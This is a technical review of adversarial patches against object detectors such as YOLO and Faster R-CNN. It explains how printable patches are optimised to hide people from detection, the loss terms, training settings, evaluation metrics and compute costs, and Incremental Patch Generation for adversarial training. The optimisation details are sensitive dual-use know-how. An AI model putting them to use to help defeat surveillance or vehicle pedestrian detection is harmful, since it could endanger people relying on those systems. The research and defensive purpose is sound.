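# Adversarial patches against object detectors: what they cost to optimise and how researchers have made them cheaper

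## What an adversarial patch does to an object detector

An object detector is a model that takes an image and returns boxes, each with a class ("person", "car", "stop sign") and a confidence score. Surveillance cameras, self-driving cars and shops without staff use them. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image, often a printed square that someone holds or sticks to a surface, whose pixels an attacker has chosen to make the detector fail. In the best-known case, a person carries the patch and the detector returns no box for that person. Finding the right pixels usually takes a long computation, and several research groups have tried to shorten it. Whether a shortcut is worthwhile depends on how much less effective the resulting patch is, and papers measure effectiveness in ways that often disagree.

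### What a detector returns

A detector computes many more boxes than it returns. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents the raw output as a list of candidates, each with box coordinates, an objectness score, and a score for every class the detector can recognise. The objectness score is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. Multiplying it by a class score gives the final confidence for that class, so a box with an objectness of 0.9 and a "person" score of 0.8 has a final confidence of 0.72.

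The detector then filters the boxes in two steps. The first drops every box below a confidence threshold, which is around 0.5 for most systems according to *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The second, non-maximum suppression, removes duplicates by keeping only the most confident box where several overlap heavily. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, which runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The definition of confidence varies slightly between detectors. *You Only Look Once* (2015), the original YOLO paper, defines it as the probability that a box contains an object multiplied by the IoU between the predicted box and the true one, so a badly placed box should score low even when it contains an object.

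YOLO is a family of one-stage detectors, which produce all boxes and scores in a single pass through the network. YOLOv2, the target in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), has one grid cell for every 32 pixels in each direction and predicts five boxes per cell, which makes 845 candidates for an image of 416 by 416 pixels. Faster R-CNN, the standard example of a two-stage detector, first slides a small window over the image features and tests nine boxes at each position (three sizes by three shapes) for the presence of an object. A second stage then classifies the promising regions. *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of regions at roughly 20,000 per image. Transformer detectors such as RT-DETR use a set of queries instead, and each query can draw on the whole image before predicting a box.

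### From classifiers to detectors

Patches began as an attack on image classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues made a sticker that changed a standard classifier's output from 97% "banana" to 99% "toaster" when placed on a table next to a banana. They expected that a detector would find a toaster where the sticker was and still recognise the rest of the scene. Liu and colleagues confirmed this in 2018 with Faster R-CNN. They then trained a patch to disrupt both box positions and class labels, and a square of 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of the image cut Faster R-CNN's usual accuracy score from 75.10% to 0.98%. In 2019 Thys and colleagues extended the attack to the detection of people, who vary far more in appearance than the stop signs used in earlier physical attacks. Their patch was a piece of cardboard about 40 cm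 square, held in front of the body.

In *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, Lee and Kolter (2019) noted that DPatch's optimisation did not keep pixel values within the range an image can hold, so the patches did not correspond to real pictures. When they added that limit, DPatch lowered YOLOv3's score only from 55.4% to 39.6%. Their own patch lowered it to 13.8% under the same limit.

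### Why a local pattern is enough

A classifier assigns one label to an image, and a single conspicuous object can determine that label. A detector scores each candidate box separately, so a patch that hides a person has to lower the score of every candidate that covers the person well. Each score only has to fall below the confidence threshold, not to zero. At a threshold of 0.5, a box whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.45 is discarded.

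The patch can do this because the network computes a box's scores from the pixels in and around the box, and the patch supplies many of those pixels. Earlier adversarial attacks added faint noise, but a patch can use any colours, so it can have a large effect on the network's internal signals. An optimiser with access to the network can calculate whether to raise or lower each pixel value to reduce the objectness score, make those changes, and repeat the process many times.

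A patch does not have to overlap an object to suppress its detection, though overlap helps. Lee and Kolter's patch suppressed detections elsewhere in the image, and most of the high raw confidence scores were on the patch. When a printed copy was placed in front of a webcam, the effect weakened with distance. Suppressing far-off detections required a larger patch, and even then some confident detections remained.

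Little beyond this is understood. *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (2024) says there is no straightforward explanation for why an optimised pattern looks the way it does. It is also unclear how the detector's design matters. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) moved a virtual camera around objects carrying a fixed patch and found that YOLOv8 failed under different views than RT-DETR. They suggest that YOLOv8, which makes dense local predictions, suffers more from disturbed texture near the object, while RT-DETR relies more on context. This explanation fits their results, but they did not test it separately.

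Transformer detectors are not necessarily safer. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) attacked eleven undefended detectors. The transformer DDETR was the most vulnerable, with an average precision for persons of 4.56%, and YOLOv7 was the most resistant, at 65.14%. The detectors did not all face the same patches, so architecture may explain only part of that gap.

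### Types of patch and of access

A hiding attack tries to remove the box around an object. A misclassification attack leaves a box in place with the wrong label, and an appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there. The score an attacker minimises can determine which of these results they get. When Thys and colleagues minimised the "person" score, alone or multiplied by objectness, the detector tended to switch to another class, and one of their patches came to look like a teddy bear and was detected as one. Minimising objectness alone avoided this and hid people best. Hiding and misclassification also need separate success counts. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) counts a hiding attack as a success when the object disappears, but a misclassification (or "altering") attack only when the object disappears and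 the chosen wrong class appears.

A universal patch is one pattern meant to work on many images. A single-image patch is much easier to make because it has to work on only one photograph. Brown and colleagues point to an attack that fooled a classifier on most images of 32 by 32 pixels by changing one pixel, chosen separately for each image, whereas their universal sticker had to cover a far larger share of the picture. Printed patches are nearly always universal because nobody can fix the camera's view in advance. Researchers therefore optimise them under random changes of size, angle, position and light, a method called Expectation over Transformation (EoT).

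An attacker with white-box access has the detector's weights and can compute gradients, which give the direction in which to change each pixel. An attacker without the weights or gradients has only black-box access, but can train the patch on a surrogate model, a detector they do have, and hope that it transfers to the target. Brown and colleagues tested transfer by training a patch on four classifiers and attacking a fifth. Transfer can fail, as it did when patches that Thys and colleagues trained on YOLOv2 did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN. Defenders usually assume white-box access, partly because they own the model and partly because it is the worst case.

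### How papers measure strength

Most papers report how far the patch lowers the detector's accuracy. A returned box is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a labelled object reaches some limit, commonly 0.5. Any other box is a false positive, and a labelled object without a matching box is a false negative. Two ratios follow:

precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

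recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

Lowering the confidence threshold admits more boxes and traces a curve of precision against recall. Average precision (AP) is the area under that curve, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) points out that the two are equal when only persons count. The suffix gives the IoU limit. mAP@.5 accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@.5:.95 averages the results for ten limits from 0.5 to 0.95 and so gives lower scores to loosely fitting boxes. In *Eigenpatches* (2023), Bayer, Becker and colleagues attacked YOLOv7 with 375 patches, which lowered mAP@.5 by 0.27 and mAP@.5:.95 by 0.36.

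The attack success rate (ASR) is a more direct measure than mAP, but its definition is less uniform. Cao and colleagues give the common form as one minus the share of labelled objects that the detector still finds. They also argue that both ASR and mAP overstate how well attacks work. A patch may break one good box into several poor ones, or shrink it to the upper half of the body. Both measures then record a miss, though a self-driving car would still brake. Their stricter rate counts a person as hidden only if no box touches them, and an image as a success if it contains at least one hidden person. This rate suits self-driving cars, but for a system that counts or tracks people, a badly placed box may be a real failure, in which case the ordinary measures don't overstate the attack.

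Scores also depend on who labels the objects. Many papers treat the detector's output on the clean images as the ground truth, which makes clean AP 100% by definition, as in Yan and colleagues and Thys and colleagues. This method needs no hand labelling, so it works with any video, but the ground truth then omits people the detector missed and includes its false alarms. A score of 14% is therefore not directly comparable between a study where clean AP was 100% and one where it was 55.4%, as in Lee and Kolter.

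An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Ten photographs contain one labelled pedestrian each. Without a patch, the detector finds nine of them, each with an IoU of 0.92, and raises no false alarms. With the patch, four pedestrians keep their good boxes, two get looser boxes with an IoU of 0.62, one gets a box around the head with an IoU of 0.3, and three get no box, including the one the detector had missed before. Better boxes have higher confidence, and each box overlaps the corresponding box from the unpatched photograph, where there is one, about as much as it overlaps the label. A plain grey patch of the same size hides one of the nine pedestrians found without a patch, and the adversarial patch hides that pedestrian too.

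| Measure | Counted over | Without patch | With patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP@.5 | 10 labelled pedestrians | 90% | 60% |
| AP@.5:.95 | 10 labelled pedestrians | 81% | 42% |
| ASR, one minus the share found | 10 labelled pedestrians | 10% | 40% |
| AP@.5, clean output as ground truth | 9 clean detections | 100% | 67% |
| ASR, clean output as ground truth | 9 clean detections | 0% | 33% |
| Strict ASR, no box touches the person | 9 clean detections | 0% | 22% |
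| ASR relative to the grey patch | 8 pedestrians found under grey | – | 12.5% |

One patch on ten photographs thus has a success rate of 40%, 33%, 22% or 12.5%, depending on how the rate is calculated. The choice of measure can also change which of two patches ranks higher. Cao and colleagues compared their own patch with one from T-SEA, an earlier method, on the small detector YOLOv3-tiny. Theirs was stronger by mAP (3.21% against 10.83%) and by ordinary ASR (92.09% against 85.28%), but T-SEA's was stronger by the strict rate they recommend (80.09% against 75.34%).

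The reported figures also depend on the confidence threshold. Lee and Kolter measured the same unpatched YOLOv3 at 55.4%, 50.3% or 40.9% mAP, depending on whether they kept boxes above 0.001, 0.1 or 0.5. With a very low threshold, a box whose confidence the patch has reduced to 0.3 can still count towards AP, although a system that runs at 0.5 would not report it. *ARMOR* (2026), a defence for aerial images, therefore reports the average objectness over all true objects alongside AP.

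Nearly all such figures come from patches pasted into images by software, which can overstate how well a patch works. Yuan and Zhang printed patches, photographed them and compared the results with digital overlays. Within one metre and at angles of 45 degrees or more, the printed patch worked in 0.19% of the photographs, compared with the 59.85% predicted from the overlays. The test used a classifier, but patches seen edge-on are also less effective against detectors.

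### Why a control patch is needed

A patch can make a detector miss an object just by covering part of it. A control patch of the same size, either grey or random noise, measures how much of the harm comes from covering. In the test by Thys and colleagues, the detector found every person without a patch (by construction) and 87.14% of them with a random-noise patch. It found only 26.46% with the patch that minimised objectness, so covering explains little of that patch's effect. It found 77.58% with the patch that minimised only the class score. That patch hid about 22% of people, compared with about 13% for noise, so more than half of its apparent success may come from covering alone.

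In *Suppress with a Patch*, Pavlitskaya, Hendl and colleagues (2022) calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by comparing the number of objects detected with the adversarial patch to the number detected with a white control patch. Using other plain colours for the control made no significant difference. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate for the same views without a patch, which removes misses caused by distance or a bad angle but not those caused by the patch covering part of the object.

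An ASR is hard to interpret without such a baseline. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) define ASR as one minus the share of objects found, and their YOLOv5 detector has a recall of 59.6% on clean images. At the same threshold, the formula would give an ASR of about 0.40 with no patch in the image.

### Who needs cheap patches

An attacker who wants a generic patch has little reason to care how much computation it takes to optimise, because, as Brown and colleagues note, somebody can make a universal patch once and share it for others to print. Computation starts to matter when the attacker needs a new patch. Thys and colleagues suggest training on footage from the place under attack, which should work better there than training on a general dataset. An attacker with little time between getting that footage and using the patch would need a fast method.

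A fair worst-case test of a detector requires patches made for that detector, so testers keep needing new ones. The benchmark by Zheng and colleagues used 94 patches, made with 13 attack methods and 11 detectors. Pavlitskaya and colleagues needed 36 hours on one older graphics card to train a single patch that was placed at random positions during training. At that rate, 94 patches would take the same card about 141 days.

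Defenders who use adversarial training, which trains the detector on attacked images so that it resists the attack, may need even more patches. Lee and colleagues argue that ordinary optimisation keeps producing similar patches, so a detector trained on a few of them remains vulnerable at other positions and angles. They therefore want many varied patches. Ideally, a defender would also make new ones as the detector changes during training, but they consider making a new patch at every training step impractical for object detection because each image allows so many placements.

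## The standard method: optimising one patch by gradient descent

Most work on reducing the computation needed to optimise patches starts from the procedure Thys and colleagues published in 2019, often listed as AdvPatch in later comparisons. It resembles training a neural network, except that the optimiser changes the patch's pixels while the network's weights stay fixed.

### The loop

Before optimising the patch, Thys and colleagues ran YOLOv2 over the INRIA dataset, which shows mostly full-length pedestrians, and kept the boxes it drew around people. These boxes determine where the patch goes, so nobody has to label the images by hand. The team preferred INRIA to larger datasets such as COCO because COCO also labels a lone hand as a person, which leaves no consistent place for a patch.

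Their patch starts as random noise. Grey works too: in *Dynamic Deception* (2026), where the aim is to make a detector report a stop sign, the patch starts as plain grey or as a picture the attacker supplies. The program then repeats five steps:

1. It takes a batch of photographs and makes a randomly altered copy of the current patch for each person. In the 2019 version it turns the copy by up to 20 degrees either way, rescales it, changes its brightness and contrast, and adds some noise.
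2. It pastes each copy at a fixed place in the person's box, the centre.
3. It runs the detector on the batch and computes a loss, a number that falls as the patch gets better at hiding people.
4. It works backwards through the detector and the pasting step to find how the loss would respond to a small change in each patch pixel (backpropagation).
5. It changes the patch pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the detector's weights alone.

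The next round uses new photographs and new random changes. Step 4 works only if every operation between the patch and the loss, including the rotation and the rescaling, has a gradient.

Step 4 is also the reason a small patch takes so long to make. The gradient has to pass back through the whole detector, however few pixels the patch has.

### The loss

The loss has three parts:

L = L_obj + αL_tv + βL_nps

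L_obj is the part that attacks the detector. For one image it is the highest objectness score among all the candidate boxes:

L_obj = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Suppose three candidate boxes around a pedestrian score 0.90, 0.86 and 0.70. L_obj is the highest score, 0.90, and the gradient shows only how to lower that one. Once it drops below 0.86, the second box determines the loss. Because the boxes overlap and share pixels, a change that lowers one score will often lower the others, but the optimiser still has to reduce any remaining high scores one at a time. Pavlitskaya and colleagues instead average the objectness scores of all candidates, so every box has some influence on every step. Neither group tested whether using the maximum or the average suppresses the boxes faster.

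L_tv, the total variation, measures how much neighbouring pixels differ. With p(i,j) for the pixel in row i and column j, it is

L_tv = Σ √[(p(i,j) − p(i+1,j))² + (p(i,j) − p(i,j+1))²]

A flat grey square scores zero and random noise scores high. The term pushes the optimiser towards smooth patterns and away from single-pixel speckle.

L_nps, the non-printability score, measures how far the patch's colours lie from those a printer can produce. For each patch pixel it takes the distance to the nearest colour c in a list of printable ones, and adds these distances up:

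L_nps = Σ min |p − c|

The weights α and β set how much smoothness and printability matter relative to hiding people. Thys and colleagues chose them by trial and error, and each trial can require another optimisation run.

The smoothness term can strengthen the attack, even though it restricts what the optimiser can draw. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed the term from their method and tested the resulting patch on three detectors. Mean average precision (mAP) under attack rose from 29.27% to 37.81% on Faster R-CNN and from 23.61% to 25.04% on YOLOv5, so the patch was weaker on both. Removing the term made almost no difference on SSD, which they had not used in the optimisation.

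Some newer detectors require a different L_obj. YOLOv10 has no objectness score, so *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* uses the confidence for the class "person" instead. YOLOv10 also trains with two output heads and normally drops one afterwards, but the attack lowers the scores of both. Yan and colleagues keep a confidence term and add two other terms, one that penalises boxes for overlapping the true pedestrian and one that interferes with non-maximum suppression.

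### What the 2019 patch achieved

Thys and colleagues found that a patch optimised to minimise objectness lowered the average precision for persons on the INRIA test images from 100% to 25.53%, while a patch of random noise lowered it only to 94.02%. Minimising the product of objectness and class score lowered it to 42.8%, and minimising the class score alone lowered it to 82.08%.

When the objectness patch failed, it was usually off-centre on the person. This is to be expected, since step 2 of the loop had always put it in the middle. The printed patch had the same weakness. After filming people holding it, the researchers judged that it worked "quite well" provided the person held it in the right place, but they gave no success rate.

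### What random transformations cost

The random changes in step 1 are an instance of Expectation over Transformation (EoT). Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019), in *APRICOT*, write the goal as

p̂ = arg min E[L(f(t(x, p)), y′)]

Here x is a random training image, t a random transformation that places the patch p in x, f the detector, and y′ the output the attacker wants. E is the average over all images and transformations, and p̂ is the patch that minimises this average loss.

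Nobody can compute that average exactly, so each step estimates it from the few images in the batch, each with its own random transformation. The estimate is noisy because a change that helps the patch when it is large and upright may make it less effective when it is small and tilted. Averaging over more draws reduces the noise, but only with the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many image passes per step. The alternative is to accept noisy steps and take more of them.

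Rendering takes the smaller share of the time. Pavlitskaya and colleagues trained patches against YOLOv3 for 500 epochs (passes through the training images). A run took about 31 hours with the patch fixed in the middle of the image and 36 hours, or 16% longer, when the patch was placed at random each time. These runs varied only the position, so a full set of rotations and colour changes could add more time.

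Training with random placement produced a patch with a success rate of 72.1% over the whole image. The patch trained in the middle of the image converged quickly and reached 95% there, but its success rate dropped to about 18% after a shift of a single pixel. An easy optimisation problem can therefore produce a patch that scores well in one position but is nearly useless in others, so claims of quick training are hard to judge without knowing the range of transformations used.

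When Pavlitskaya and colleagues printed patches optimised with only their position varied, no object's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.5. They then added to the optimisation random changes of hue, brightness, saturation and contrast, rotations of up to 15 degrees, and patch sizes from 60 to 120 pixels. With these changes, the average success rate with random placement was 56.1%, well below that of the purely digital patches.

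The transformation ranges have to match the conditions of use. Braunegg and colleagues optimised 60 patches for appearing attacks, with all rotations and with sizes from 5% to 50% of the image, and 20 volunteers photographed the prints in public places. When tested on patches optimised against it, Faster R-CNN reported the intended object for 50% of the digital insertions but 17% of the photographed patches. For RetinaNet, the rate fell from 39% to 3%. The photographed patches typically filled about 2% of the picture. If both percentages refer to area, most of them were smaller than any size used in the optimisation.

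### A formula for the cost

The running time of the loop is roughly

time ≈ epochs × training images × time per image pass × number of detectors attacked

Multiplying the first two factors gives the number of image passes, which does not depend on the hardware. INRIA has 614 training images with people, according to *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), so 100 epochs take 61,400 image passes. Some papers count iterations (batches) instead of epochs, in which case the number of image passes is iterations times batch size.

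Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 10,000 images for 500 epochs, or 5 million passes, in 36 hours, which works out to about 26 milliseconds per pass. They ran YOLOv3 on images of 416 by 416 pixels with an older graphics card (a GTX 1080 Ti). At the same speed, 61,400 passes would take about 27 minutes, and a set of 375 patches, the number *Eigenpatches* used, would take about a week.

Each detector added to the loss requires its own forward and backward passes, so Zhu and colleagues used two detectors even though three produced a slightly stronger patch.

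The formula does not include the number of values the optimiser adjusts. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) calls ordinary pixel-by-pixel patches "computationally heavy" and replaces them with a mosaic of 256 coloured cells. The optimiser moves only the cells' centres, so it adjusts 512 numbers instead of the 196,608 colour values in a patch of 256 by 256 pixels. But each step still needs a full pass through the detector, the run on INRIA still lasts 100 epochs, and the paper reports no time saved. The mosaics were also much weaker than ordinary patches when pasted on people in the usual way. They brought average precision to between 0.39 and 0.42, compared with 0.45 for random mosaics in the same colours. They did much better as clothing that covered most of the body, where the best one lowered average precision from 0.70 to 0.26. The mosaic's advantage is that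 it looks like camouflage.

The formula leaves out the search for α and β, the loading of images from disk, and any tests of the patch during the run. It also holds only if the first attempt succeeds.

### Why reported times range from hours to days

Thys and colleagues reported neither a running time nor a number of epochs, so everyone who repeated their method had to choose how long to run it. Published times for the method and its close variants range from 3.5 hours, reported in work on generative models, to 49.4 hours for the baseline of Lee and colleagues, who used 23,453 images.

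The formula accounts for some of these times. Liang, Li and Huang (2021), in *We Can Always Catch You*, ran the loop for 10,000 iterations, with "dozens" of COCO images in each, which took six hours per patch on average. That is 2.2 seconds per iteration, enough for 83 image passes at 26 milliseconds each, which is consistent with "dozens" of images. Making 50 attacked images to test a defence took them hundreds of hours.

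The formula fails for *Adversarial YOLO* (2021), a defence trained on many patches. Each patch took a full day to optimise on INRIA with one graphics card. At 26 milliseconds per pass, a day is enough for about 5,400 epochs. The runs were unlikely to be that long, because the step size fell to a tenth every 50 epochs and the patch would have stopped changing after a few hundred. Each image probably took far longer than 26 milliseconds, perhaps because images loaded slowly or tests were frequent. *Adversarial YOLO* got 200 patches from 20 runs by saving ten at regular intervals during each run, though patches from the same run are presumably more alike than patches from separate runs.

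In the longest runs, the stopping rule affects the running time most. Lei, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Using Frequency Attention to Make Adversarial Patch Powerful Against Person Detector*, continued each run until the success rate hardly rose. This took about 45 hours on an A100, a much faster card than the one used in the 36-hour runs. They trained on 12,000 images, about 20 times as many as INRIA has, and each image was 612 by 612 pixels, more than twice the pixel count of the usual 416 by 416. They also kept whichever patch scored best on the 4,000 test images. This testing takes time that the formula does not include, and choosing the patch on the test set inflates the final score.

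A speed-up measured in hours therefore depends not only on the method but also on the graphics card, the image size, the dataset size and how long the researchers chose to run the optimisation. Counting image passes instead removes the effect of the card, but the number of epochs can still differ widely between papers that use the same loop.

### Settings that matter at the same cost

Some choices change the strength of the patch without changing the number of image passes. Pavlitskaya and colleagues compare these choices most systematically, and they also measured how much results vary by chance. When they repeated one run with ten different random seeds, the success rate, averaged over the last five epochs of each run, varied by up to 3.75 percentage points. Within the last five epochs of a single run, it varied by up to 2.15 points. A difference of two or three points between single runs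 is therefore weak evidence that one choice is better than another. Lei and colleagues, for instance, report an overall gain of 2.56 points over the 2019 method, but they used a different setting and do not report its random variation.

The starting pattern made no clear difference to the patch's final strength. Pavlitskaya and colleagues tried black, white, grey, uniform noise and normally distributed noise. Optimisation converged faster from normally distributed noise, so they kept it, but they do not say how many epochs it saved.

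In a test on only eight images, patches smaller than 60 by 60 pixels stayed below a 50% success rate, while a patch of 100 by 100, which covers 5.78% of the image, exceeded 90%. Anything larger added little. A larger patch takes no more computation to optimise, because the detector processes the whole image whatever the patch size, but size is limited in practice because somebody has to carry the patch.

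For placement, they proposed a growing window. The patch starts in the middle of the image, and the area in which it may appear widens with each epoch, so that the optimiser faces an easy problem first and a harder one later. The idea is plausible, and the result was far better than a fixed position. It was not better than simply placing the patch at random from the start:

| Placement during training | Same position for the whole batch | New position for each image in the batch |
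|---|---|---|
| Fixed in the middle | 18.2% | – |
| Growing window | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Random | 72.1% | 73.5% |

The growing window also took the same 36 hours as random placement. Varying the position within a batch raised the rate by about one point in both cases, which is less than the spread between seeds, though the comparison used only five runs per variant. It also made the loss fall more smoothly, as expected if each step averages over several positions.

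In another study from the same institute, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022) tried 33 patch positions against a detector that combines four video frames. Average precision changed by only a few percentage points. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that placement matters if each patch was tested at the position it was trained for. Moving a patch away from that position would then have a large effect, even though the attacker's choice of training position would make little difference.

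Step size can decide whether a run succeeds. Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, optimised patches to remove every box YOLOv3 found in a single photograph. An 80 by 80 patch succeeded after 5,000 epochs with a learning rate (the setting that scales each change to the pixels) of 0.5, but at 0.01 or 0.02 it had still not succeeded after 15,000. A 60 by 60 patch left four boxes at 0.02 and one at 0.5. They conclude that smaller patches gain more from large steps. With one photograph, each epoch is presumably one image pass, so the successful run took 5,000 passes, less than a tenth as many as 100 epochs on INRIA. The same learning rates may not help a universal patch, because large steps also amplify the noise that EoT introduces. For universal patches, Pavlitskaya and colleagues used 0.1 and saw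 no advantage in lower values.

An attacker can also take large steps first and small ones later, which is now standard practice. Bao (2020) did this in *Sparse Adversarial Attack to Object Detection* for thin cross-shaped patches against YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN. He writes that large early steps sped up the optimisation "tremendously" and helped it avoid poor local solutions, but he gives no times or comparison with a constant step, so the size of the speed-up is unknown. He made every step a whole multiple of 1/255, the smallest difference an ordinary image file can store, so that rounding would not undo the last refinements.

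### How late in a run a patch still improves

Stopping the optimisation early would be the simplest way to reduce computation if patches gained most of their strength early, but the evidence for that is mixed. In the DPatch experiments, Liu and colleagues ran the optimisation against Faster R-CNN for 200,000 iterations. The detector's mAP fell fastest in the first 40,000, but for a patch meant to be detected as a television it kept falling until about 180,000. For a patch meant to be detected as a bicycle, the class part of the loss was close to zero after about 100,000 iterations, so an attacker who needed only the wrong label could have stopped then. The part of the loss for the box's position was still fairly high at the end of the run.

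*UV-Attack* (2025), which makes patterns for people to wear, shows a similar trend. Total variation rose quickly in the first few epochs and then levelled off, while mAP kept falling, so the pattern kept improving after its complexity had stopped increasing. Yan and colleagues likewise found that more iterations gave stronger patches against YOLOv5.

Other results suggest that patches stop improving earlier. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report 72.1% for random placement after 500 epochs, but they give the same figure in a comparison of what they describe as 100-epoch runs. If both descriptions are right, the last 400 epochs, which took about 29 of the 36 hours, brought no measurable improvement. In the single-photograph experiments, the 60 by 60 patch never removed the last box, and the confidence of that box did not decrease even after 100,000 epochs.

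The step-size schedule makes these loss curves harder to interpret. In the Voronoi study, the learning rate starts at 0.01 and falls by a factor of ten every 25 epochs, so the last quarter of the run uses steps a thousand times smaller than the first, though each image takes just as much computation. A flat curve then may mean that the patch is as good as it can get, or only that the steps have become too small to change it. To tell which, one would have to raise the step size again and see whether the loss falls further.

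### Settings in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers still use this loop, and nearly all use Adam or its close relative AdamW, but they have few other settings in common. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* lowers the learning rate only after 50 epochs without improvement. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) uses the default settings of ART, a public library of attacks, for DPatch and the later version by Lee and Kolter. The table gives image passes per detector, assuming each INRIA epoch covers all 614 images.

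| Work | Length of run | Initial learning rate | Image passes per detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* | at most 1,000 iterations of 16 images | 5.0 | at most 16,000 |
| *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* | 200 epochs, own store images | 0.03 | – |
| *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* | 150 epochs, INRIA | 0.01 | 92,100 |
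| Yan and colleagues | 25 epochs, INRIA or COCO | 0.02 | 15,350 on INRIA |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,000 epochs, INRIA | 0.03 | 614,000 |
| *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* | 100 epochs, INRIA | 0.01 | 61,400 |

The learning rates can be compared only between papers that store pixel values on the same scale. A step of 5.0 makes sense for values from 0 to 255 but not for values from 0 to 1.

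The widest gap is between two April 2026 papers from the same university that share three authors. Zhu and colleagues train for 40 times as many epochs as Yan and colleagues, and against two detectors at once, so they make 80 times as many passes in total. Yan and colleagues use larger images, 640 by 640 pixels instead of 416 by 416, so the gap in computing time is smaller, perhaps by a factor of two.

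The longer run did not produce a clearly stronger patch. The two papers score attacks differently, but both include the 2019 method as a baseline. On YOLOv5, Yan and colleagues lowered mAP to 6.19%, compared with 13.39% for the baseline. Zhu and colleagues reached 23.61% on COCO, compared with 25.24% for the baseline, but on PASCAL VOC the baseline was slightly stronger than their patch (18.55% against 19.15%). These results do not isolate the effect of run length, because the two papers also used different losses, and Zhu and colleagues were targeting detectors the attacker cannot access, where their lead over the baseline was larger.

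The length of the original run matters when judging a claimed speed-up. A shortcut that reduced Zhu and colleagues' run to a tenth of its length would still need 61,400 image passes per detector, four times as many as Yan and colleagues use on INRIA without a shortcut.

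## Incremental Patch Generation: fewer images for each patch

The most direct way to cut the number of image passes is to train each patch on fewer images. Lee and colleagues did this in August 2025 with Incremental Patch Generation (IPG), which they designed to produce many varied patches for adversarial training. One standard patch took them about two days, so 25 would have taken more than seven weeks on one graphics card. IPG made 25 in under five days. These patches were weaker, though how much weaker depends on how one accounts for the harm that any square of the same size would do to the detector.

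### How the method works

IPG keeps the standard loop but changes which images go into it. The patch starts as random noise, and the program then repeats four steps:

1. It draws a small random sample from the attacker's images, about 550 in the main experiment.
2. It optimises the patch on that sample for 200 epochs, lowering the learning rate from 0.2 to 0.001 along the way.
3. It saves a copy of the patch.
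4. It resets the learning rate to 0.2, draws a new sample and continues from the patch it has just saved.

Each round produces one patch, and only the first round starts from noise. The learning rate falls to 1/200 of its starting value during each round, then resets for the next. Without the reset, the next patch would be almost a copy of the last.

For step 1, Lee and colleagues use Poisson sampling. If the attacker has n images and wants about d of them, the sampler goes through the images one by one and includes each with probability d/n, independently of the others. With n = 23,453 and d = 550, that probability is 2.35%. The sample size varies from round to round, with a standard deviation of

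√(d × (1 − d/n)) = √(550 × 0.977) ≈ 23

so most samples contain between 500 and 600 images. Any two samples have about 13 images in common on average. Over 25 rounds the sampler draws about 10,500 different images, or 45% of those available.

Lee and colleagues write that they prefer Poisson sampling to an ordinary random sampler because it improves generalisation and makes the patches less dependent on a particular batch. They adapted the algorithm from *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024), which studies differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one record. Poisson sampling makes that guarantee easier to calculate because each batch is independent of the others. That paper compares the privacy of Poisson sampling with that of shuffling, but not how well the resulting models generalise.

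For patches, the only difference between Poisson sampling and drawing exactly 550 images at random is that the sample size varies by a few percent, which has no obvious benefit. Shuffling the images and dividing them into separate groups of 550 would use more of the data, with 13,750 different images over 25 rounds. Lee and colleagues tested neither alternative.

### Timings and attack strength

Lee and colleagues attacked YOLOv5l6, a large version of YOLOv5, trained on the 80 object classes of COCO. They assumed that the attacker has 20% of the training images, or 23,453 images. They ran everything on one RTX 4090 graphics card and tested the patches only in software.

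The loss is the highest product of objectness and class score. Thys and colleagues found that this product worked less well than objectness alone for hiding people. However, it gave the highest success rate for hiding attacks in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, an earlier study that shares three authors with the IPG paper.

Each patch is 64 by 64 pixels and is rescaled to cover 25% to 30% of the image. If these percentages refer to area, the patches cover four to five times as much of the image as the 100 by 100 patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues used. They may instead refer to side length, as in the store study, which set patch size for its appearing attacks by multiplying a side length by 0.25 to 0.40. The IPG patches would then cover about 6% to 9% of the image.

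The standard patch took 49.40 hours and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.669. IPG produced 25 patches in 112.55 hours, with a mean ASR of 0.600. Lee and colleagues then repeated the run with smaller samples. In the table, the time per patch is the total time divided by 25, and the number of image passes is the sample size multiplied by 200 epochs.

| Run | Images per patch | Hours per patch | Image passes per patch | Speed-up per patch | ASR |
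|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23,453 | 49.40 | not stated | 1 | 0.669 |
| IPG | 550 | 4.50 | 110,000 | 11.0 | 0.600 |
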